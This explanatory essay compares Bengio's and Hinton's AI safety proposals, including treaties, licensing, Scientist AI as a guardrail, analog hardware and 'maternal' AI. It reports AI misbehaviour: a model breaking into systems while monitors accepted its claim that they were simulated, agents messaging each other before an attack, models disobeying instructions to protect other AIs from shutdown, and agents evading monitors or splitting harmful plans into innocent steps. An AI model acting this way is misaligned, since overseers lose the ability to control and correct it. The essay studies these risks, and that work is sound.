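A company that publishes a model's weights lets anyone run, copy and further train the model, including to remove its safety restrictions. In 2023 Bengio proposed that only licensed people and organizations should have access to the code and trained models of AI systems above a certain level of ability. Hinton has compared releasing the largest models to selling nuclear weapons at RadioShack, the electronics chain.

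LeCun and many academics object that researchers need open models to study, and that without them a few companies would control the technology. Bengio accepts much of this. In 2024 he thought that releasing weights might still do more good than harm, because it let academics do safety research on models too weak to cause a catastrophe. But a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it can't repair a flaw in them as it could in a model it runs itself. He thought elected governments, not company chiefs, should decide when models had become too dangerous to release.

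For models past that point, he suggested letting trusted researchers inspect the code under technical controls that prevent them from taking it away. This would preserve some outside scrutiny, but if the company chose the researchers, it could leave out its critics. Anyone can study open weights without permission, and controlled access would lose that advantage however well it worked.

In July 2024 an American government agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended monitoring their risks instead. Developers kept releasing stronger open-weight models. Even OpenAI, which had kept its language models closed for years, published the weights of two in August 2025.

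### A third for safety

The joint paper asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Hinton told CBS in April 2025 that the companies should give safety research about a third of their computing power. For researchers who work on the largest models, computing power may matter more than money, because they can't run their experiments without it.

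OpenAI's experience shows that a voluntary share can be fragile. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and one of the team's leaders complained on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power.

A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and companies would have an incentive to stretch it. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, and a company could count most of that work towards the required third. Bengio made a related complaint in 2026, writing that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. An outside auditor could prevent some of this stretching by counting only work whose results the company publishes,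 or that it would not have done for commercial reasons. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU's AI Act set a required share for safety research.

### Laboratories that no company owns

Bengio told the Senate that some defensive research was too dangerous to publish or to leave to companies, because researchers might have to build something close to a rogue AI to learn how to stop one. He proposed a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight and ideally run by noncommercial, nongovernmental organizations. He preferred several laboratories to one because they could pursue different ideas and the work could continue if one was lost or corrupted.

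Bengio's plan has to balance two dangers. A government that ran one of the laboratories alone might use its results to dominate others, but governments might refuse to fund a laboratory they had no say in. LawZero has public money from two countries, but it is a single organization, not the network of laboratories he described.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton suggested a looser arrangement, in which countries would set up institutes to study how to make AI not want to take control, and share what they learned. He thought that methods for making AI benevolent could be largely separate from methods for making it more intelligent, so a country could share the first kind without helping its rivals compete. It's not clear that the two are that separate. Having people rate a model's answers, for example, began as a safety research technique, and it helped turn language models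 into the products that set off the race.

### Treaties and the race with China

In 2023 Bengio asked for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In September 2026 he was still asking for controls like those on nuclear arms, according to AFP's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The usual objection is that China would ignore such a treaty, or would win if the West slowed down.

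The argument depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is. Suppose two countries can each race or slow down. Winning is worth 100 points, a tie 50 and losing 0. A country that races has some chance of losing control of its AI. If it does, both countries lose 1,000 points. The table shows how many points one country can expect on average.

| Risk from each racing country | Its own choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
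|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Slow down | 50 | −10 |
| 1% | Race | 89 | 29 |
| 10% | Slow down | 50 | −100 |
| 10% | Race | −10 | −150 |

If the risk of extinction is 1%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect 29 points each, when slowing down together would give them 50 each. To slow down together, they need a treaty, and each needs to know that the other is keeping to it. If the risk is 10%, each country does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does, so it should slow down even without a treaty. The numbers are invented, and a government that sees defeat as almost as bad as extinction would race in both cases.

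Bengio made the same point in 2024, when he wrote that a rogue superintelligence would not respect borders. He also named two conditions for a successful treaty: a common interest and a way to verify compliance. Based on the figures in the table, one condition can partly make up for the other, since countries that are frightened enough have less need to check on one another.

Verification is difficult because software is easy to hide. Bengio's best answer was to control the advanced chips used for training, which only a few companies can make. Engineers might design them to run only code approved by an authority that both sides had chosen. He acknowledged that this could fail if the cost of training fell by many orders of magnitude, which he called possible but far from certain. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold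 in a little over four years. By then, older or less advanced chips might be enough to train a model that needs a cluster of advanced chips today.

The nuclear comparison is also only partly encouraging. In his October 2026 letter, Bengio recalled that the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until 1957. Inspections could work then partly because enriching uranium takes a large plant. If AI treaties took as long, they would arrive after most of the dates Hinton and Bengio now give for superintelligence.

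Both men have tried to get Chinese support. In March 2024 they signed a statement in Beijing with leading Chinese scientists, proposing that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. In September 2025 they backed a call for governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so by early December. Bengio now rejects the argument about competition with China outright because, he says, neither the US nor China is prepared to build AI safely.

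Some American politicians also think the United States can strengthen AI safety rules without losing the AI race, a view that PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) attributes to the senator. This is plausible for audits and incident reports, which take up little of a company's time. It is much less plausible for a long pause, which would have to be justified by an agreement with China or by a judgement that the danger outweighs the lost lead.

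### Income support

Hinton has said more than Bengio about money for displaced workers. In 2018 he told Ford that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, was a very sensible idea. In May 2024 he told the BBC that he had recommended one to officials in Downing Street, and the British government responded that it had no plans to introduce one. Hinton expected AI to increase wealth but feared that most of it would go to the rich.

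NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* describes Hinton disputing, in a discussion with Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025, the idea that new technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. A basic income would only partly address job losses, as Hinton says, because many people get their sense of worth from their work. It would not reduce the risk of extinction. Bengio was also open to a basic income in 2018, but income support was not among the measures he proposed to the Senate or the UN.

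### The Nobel Prize and the appeals of 2026

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work from the 1980s that made modern neural networks possible. He told CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, that he had dreamt of winning a Nobel for working out how the brain works, but "I won one anyway". The prize made politicians and journalists more likely to listen to him, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because the committee wasn't judging that.

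At a press conference in October 2024, Hinton said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired OpenAI's Sam Altman. He was referring to Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman the year before. Hinton also accused Altman of caring more about profit than safety. He has since spoken publicly about other causes too, and in June 2026 he told Scientific American that the Trump administration was undermining American science.

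On 16 September 2026 Hinton privately briefed senators at Sanders's invitation. The other speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had just investigated the Hugging Face attack. A week later Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies' race was the result of their own choices and "not a law of nature". He said they could slow down if they wanted to, though nobody should count on it. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

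On 8 October Bengio urged the companies' employees to leave if they truly prioritized safety. The obvious objection is that the most cautious people would leave first, making the companies more dangerous. Some of OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed its agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their efforts were not slowing the race enough, and he quoted Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, who described "almost resignation" among colleagues who simply tried to do their own work safely.

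Bengio's advice to leave is most persuasive for researchers who make models more capable, because their departure would directly slow the race. It is least persuasive for the people who monitor those models, because outsiders cannot replace them. Bengio also had an interest in whether his readers followed the advice, since he told them that LawZero needed people like them.

Hinton has been gentler with the companies. He praised Google when he left it, and Kennedy reports that in November 2026 Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its own technology. Bengio gives such warnings less credit. He wrote in his letter that the companies' heads were not acting like leaders who believed they had a choice.

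### Regulation that suits the companies

Some critics think the companies want regulation because they expect to shape it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout points out that the companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. Each would free them from rules that already apply. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Paul Barrett goes further in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), treating the chief executives' talk of catastrophe as misdirection.

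Licensing carries a similar danger even if nobody intends it. If an audit costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. A law can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did, but then it doesn't cover the cheap and capable models that worried Newsom.

Bengio anticipated some of this in 2023, when he proposed that a substantial fraction of licensed organizations should have to serve the public good instead of shareholders. The following year he suggested putting independent scientists and members of the public on company boards, and having non-profits compete to design better safety tests. He also pointed out that the industry had weakened or blocked laws in many countries. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they saw strict safety rules as a way to shut out competitors.

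By 2026 the companies were asking for rules, so their earlier opposition is less reassuring than it was. The important test of a rule is whether it lets anyone outside the industry stop a dangerous model. A licence that depends on independent experts would do that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to set up a standards body, according to AFP, but it might not meet this test if its members write the standards and judge their own compliance. The antitrust problem is easier to avoid, because competitors may need an exemption from competition law to agree among themselves to hold back, but not to obey a limit that a government has set for all of them.

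## Their technical proposals for safe AI

A government can require companies to prove that an AI system is safe, but somebody still has to work out how to build a safe one. Apart from his policy work, Bengio now spends nearly all his time on this problem. Hinton has put forward two ideas and left others to develop them. Bengio wants to build safe AI around a core that has no goals, whereas Hinton assumes that a superintelligence will have goals and hopes that looking after people can be one of them.

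### A system that explains and predicts

Bengio calls his system Scientist AI because it is meant to explain the world rather than change it. He and 12 co-authors described the design in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over those theories. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard for it to carry a plan from one to the next.

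*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities. The proposal starts from the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome over another. A weather model already works this way, since it predicts rain whether or not people want it.

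A theory's weight in the average depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its starting weight.

### How averaging leads to caution

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software update on a hospital's computers, and two theories fit everything known about the update equally well. According to theory A, the update is routine and has a 0.1% chance of disabling the patient monitors. According to theory B, it conflicts with the monitors' software, and the chance is 50%. B takes three more bits to write down, so it has an eighth of A's weight. Out of a total of 1, A gets 8/9 and B gets 1/9:

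chance of harm = (8/9 × 0.001) + (1/9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%

If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 1%, Scientist AI would block the update. A system that relied on the more likely theory alone would put the risk at 0.1% and allow the update. Bengio and his co-authors say that ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network that relies entirely on one good explanation scores as well as a network that accounts for several.

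Evidence can remove the objection. If the technicians run a test and the result is ten times as likely under A as under B, A's weight becomes 80 times B's. The chance of harm falls to about 0.7%, and the update can go ahead.

The caution could fail if B took ten extra bits to write down instead of three. By the same arithmetic, B would then start with about a thousandth of A's weight, and the estimated risk would be only 0.15%. A theory's length also depends on the language used to write it, and the authors leave open how to choose that language.

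It would be worse if the system never considered B, because averaging protects people only from dangers that the system has considered. The paper compares the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can make good guesses about where to look but can't be sure of having found every peak.

### A check on other AI systems

Bengio wants Scientist AI to help with scientific research and eventually with designing a safe superintelligence, but its first use would be as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action will cause various kinds of harm, and block the action if that chance is above a limit people have set. This requires only a prediction, so the guardrail itself doesn't need to be an agent.

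A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm, would stay well under a 1% limit every time. But the chance that at least one of them does harm is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The guardrail would therefore also have to judge whole plans, including plans that an agent has divided into innocent-looking steps.

It is not clear how capable the guardrail must be. The 2025 paper says it must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on AI risk, that it would need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. Later in the interview, though, he said that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. Both statements can be true if a small specialist can match a large generalist at spotting danger,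 but this still has to be tested.

A guardrail is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it watches. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety methods, including Scientist AI, with this concern in mind. Bengio's first version of Scientist AI may not meet this condition, because he plans to make it by further training an existing language model. Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's own reasoning that the systems it had entered were simulated. A full Scientist AI should be less prone to this mistake because of how it treats claims made by people and other AIs.

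### What people say and what is true

A language model learns to continue text, so it learns to say what a person might say. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text with labels added. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe goes into the training data as evidence that the company said so, which leaves open whether the product is safe.

The system must then explain why the company said it. One possible explanation is always that the claim is true, so the system has to estimate how likely that is. Others might involve the company's profits or ignorance. A small part of the data is statements labelled as facts, such as checked proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements. These teach the system the format people can later use to ask what is true rather than what somebody would say.

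There are few verified facts about psychology or politics, where many of the important questions lie. Bengio and his colleagues assume that what the system learns about truth in mathematics will carry over to these fields, and they accept that this needs testing. If it doesn't carry over, Bengio expects the system to give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Those probabilities would accurately reflect the system's uncertainty, but a guardrail that gave them for every question would block nearly all actions.

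The training method also gives the system no reward for what happens after it answers. The system improves only by explaining a fixed set of past data. Bengio objects strongly to such rewards, and once showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." He told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for its future accuracy could gain by lying, if the lie got it more computing power or made the world simpler to predict, as a world without people would be.

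### The proof of July 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to turn these ideas into a mathematical argument. Their main result limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Random starting weights could produce many different predictors, some of which do worse than others on the training data. R is the largest share of these predictors that are dangerous at any one level of performance. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share.

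The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious harmful plan needs many wrong safety judgements that fit together. Suppose a plan needs the guardrail to approve 50 harmful actions, and a random predictor has an independent 50% chance of approving each one. Then R, the chance that it approves all 50, is (1/2)^50, or about one in a quadrillion. Even if training multiplied R by a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be about one in a billion.

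But the errors may not be independent. A predictor that wrongly treated a whole network of computers as simulated could approve all 50 actions because of that single mistake. Such predictors might not be rare, and training could also favour them by accident. The researchers expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, but this is only a plausibility argument, and the proof assumes a limit on C. They have proved that a predictor is very unlikely to be dangerous if certain conditions hold, but nobody has yet shown that a real system meets those conditions.

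The result covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse or errors caused by missing data. The paper describes what the step that labels the training data must achieve, but does not give a finished method for it.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Companies want AI that can act, so a system that only answers questions won't replace their agents. Bengio had warned in 2023 that people could easily turn a safe tool into an agent, and by April 2026 he planned to do so himself in a controlled way. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The system would then choose the action most likely to succeed among those that are safe enough.

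An agent that searches hard for actions that work may also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions and the agent considers 50,000 of them, about five will get through. Bengio proposes using the same neural network for the agent and the guardrail and training them together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The system would also estimate how uncertain each of its answers is and refuse to act when the uncertainty is too great.

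Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he could reuse the predictor's mathematics to give the agent the same kind of guarantee. However, the July paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor, so it supports only the predictor itself, the part of the plan that companies want least.

The July paper contains no experiments. In April Bengio described two he wanted to run. In one, researchers would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would further train a larger existing model and measure whether it became less deceptive without becoming less capable. The second is cheaper and closer to something companies could use, but the mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

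The only finding he reported was that most open-weight models scored lower on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether Scientist AI's training has reduced a model's real ability.

### LawZero and its money

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It began with about US$30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*. The Logic reports that the Gates Foundation later gave it a grant. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy and that he was negotiating with governments for much more.

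The government money came on 16 September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) gives the amount as 300 million Canadian dollars, but LawZero (2026) announced it as "up to" that sum. The "more than $200 million" in Bengio's October letter is evidently the same money in American dollars. It will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada.

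In April, Bengio thought hundreds of millions would be enough to show that the method works, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero can therefore afford the demonstration but needs companies or governments to build the finished system.

### Would it be useful, and would it stay without goals?

One objection is that the qualities that make AI useful also make it dangerous. An AI that never acts can't run experiments, and for years language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were bad at using a web page. Bengio replies that a good predictor can work out which experiment would teach people most. The technicians' test in the hospital example was worth running because the two theories predicted different results. He also thinks the system could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

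The first reply is convincing for science. The problem with the second is that a record of someone's actions can leave out what they knew when they acted, as Genewein and colleagues described with the doctor and the stethoscope. A system that learns by doing doesn't have this problem.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models, because it would have to reason in steps it can check against each other. His interviewer doubted this, since companies would surely invest in a method that gave them better AI. Bengio answered that companies didn't really understand his work because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition left them little attention for anything new. He published the mathematics in July, so only the second explanation still holds.

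Another objection is that a predictor might acquire goals anyway. Even an honest predictor can influence events. If voters trust it completely, the candidate it predicts will win an election may win because of the prediction, so it could in effect choose between two correct predictions. Bengio proposes having the predictor estimate what would happen if it gave a particular answer. That question has only one correct reply, and the software around the predictor can then apply published rules to determine whether to release the answer.

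A goal could also be hidden inside one of the theories. The 2025 paper argues that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, and that ten extra bits would cut its weight about a thousandfold. But the system must already be able to describe scheming people in order to predict them, so a hidden agenda might not add many bits.

The system might also have learned something it can't put into words. Bengio accepts in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold knowledge, but says that it won't lie and that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. But for a guardrail, withholding can be as bad as lying. If the system has learned to recognize a dangerous pattern but can't express it, it may still give the agent's action a low estimate of harm.

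Scientist AI would also do nothing to stop people from misusing it. Bengio said in April that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, because he could now see a way to prevent loss of control.

### Whether it will come in time

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because AI is advancing so fast and is so expensive to match. Bengio's and Hinton's own timelines support that worry. In April 2026 Bengio said it would take a year or two of engineering to build and demonstrate the system. Somebody would then have to train a full-scale version. Hinton thought in October that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare.

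Bengio's answer is to produce something usable at every stage. An imperfect guardrail could come first and gain time to develop the agent. He also says Scientist AI can use the same network designs and training tools as current models, so only the data labels and the training objective need to change. This is a good reply for the guardrail, but the full system depends on billions of dollars from companies that are racing each other, and he can't control whether they provide it.

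Wiblin also asked Bengio why people shouldn't work on ordinary safety measures instead. If those measures could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would remove 40 percentage points, whereas a perfect method developed later could remove only the last ten. Bengio joked that going to zero was infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, but his serious answer was that people should do both. He is right, because LawZero's budget is tiny compared with what the companies spend. If LawZero had even a small chance of removing those ten points, it would be worth the money.

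### Hinton's analog hardware

Hinton worked on analog hardware at Google to save energy. After he left, he suggested in a 2023 Wired interview that analog hardware might also be safer. Because nobody can copy what an analog machine has learned, thousands of machines can't combine their learning into a single mind.

An analog AI would avoid some of the dangers that most worry both men. It couldn't copy its program to other computers, so people could shut it down for good by switching off one machine. It would also learn from other machines slowly, at about the pace a student learns from a teacher.

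Hinton specified analog hardware but did not explain how to make it competitive. Forward-Forward, his learning procedure for such machines, worked on small problems but fell behind as the networks grew. A company that chose analog hardware for safety would give up the main advantage of digital AI while its rivals kept it. The idea would therefore have little effect without a worldwide ban on large digital systems, which Hinton has not proposed.

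Analog hardware would also take away some of the best tools for studying AI. Anthropic investigated the break-ins of 2026 partly by running the same models again. With analog hardware, nobody could run an exact copy of the model that misbehaved.

### Hinton's maternal AI

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's care for her child. He thought companies were wrong to plan on keeping AI submissive, because a much more intelligent system would get around any control. A baby gets its way with its mother, who is more intelligent, because she cares what happens to it.

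He also argued that the care would last. A superintelligent AI might be able to rewrite itself, but one that cared about people wouldn't want to remove that feeling, because without it people might die. Here the argument about subgoals works in people's favor, since an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal. But an AI whose idea of care was slightly wrong would have the same reason to resist when people tried to correct it.

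Hinton told the conference that he didn't know how, technically, to make an AI care for people as a mother does. Evolution shaped mothers over millions of years, through hormones and the survival of children whose mothers looked after them. The obvious method for AI is to reward caring behaviour, but that might only teach a system what looks like care to the people giving the rewards. An AI would also have to look after billions of people who want incompatible things, while a parent looks after a few children.

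Critics can fairly say that "maternal instincts" is an aim without a method. Hinton responds by calling for research to find one, including through the network of national institutes he proposed in Shanghai. The aim has some value by itself, since researchers who adopt it would look for motives that would persist in an AI after humans lost control of it, instead of ways to keep control forever. But very little such research has happened in the year since he proposed the aim, and in November 2026 Hinton was still complaining that people put too little effort into the problem.

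Bengio told 80,000 Hours about tests in which models disobeyed instructions so that other AI systems would not be shut down. He thinks they learned this from human writing, because protecting others like oneself is very human and he can't see how it would help the model. If he is right, training can produce something like care without anyone intending it, though in this case the models protected other AIs and not people.

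The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, objected to the aim itself. She told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve people's dignity and their power to decide for themselves. Hinton later said that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, which supports her objection. A good mother gradually hands control to her child as it grows, but people would never catch up with the AI.

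### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What someone must still solve | What researchers have tested | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Labelling the data, and making an agent as safe as the predictor | The mathematics, under assumptions | It overlooks a danger, or is too cautious to use |
| Analog hardware | A learning method that works in large networks | Brain-like learning on small problems | Companies keep using digital machines |
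| Maternal AI | How to create care and direct it at people | No method exists to test | It cares in the wrong way and resists correction |

Bengio's proposal is much easier to check than Hinton's maternal AI. If a guardrail gives each of many actions a 5% chance of harm, researchers can simulate those actions and see whether about one in twenty does harm. They can't test maternal care in the same way, because an AI that cares about people may behave just like one that is cooperating only until it no longer needs them.

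Simple tests would not show whether Scientist AI is honest either. If a predictor lied on the 50 questions that mattered out of a million and answered the rest honestly, it would be wrong on only 0.005% of them, and its average accuracy would hardly change. This is why Bengio wants a proof as well as experiments, and why the assumptions about C and R are important.

The two approaches could work together, with Bengio's guardrail checking the actions of an AI that developers had tried to make caring. People would still have to tell the guardrail what counts as harm. Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language and have the system consider every plausible interpretation. An action that keeps people safe by taking a decision away from them is harmful on Li's interpretation but might be good care on Hinton's, so a cautious guardrail would probably block it.
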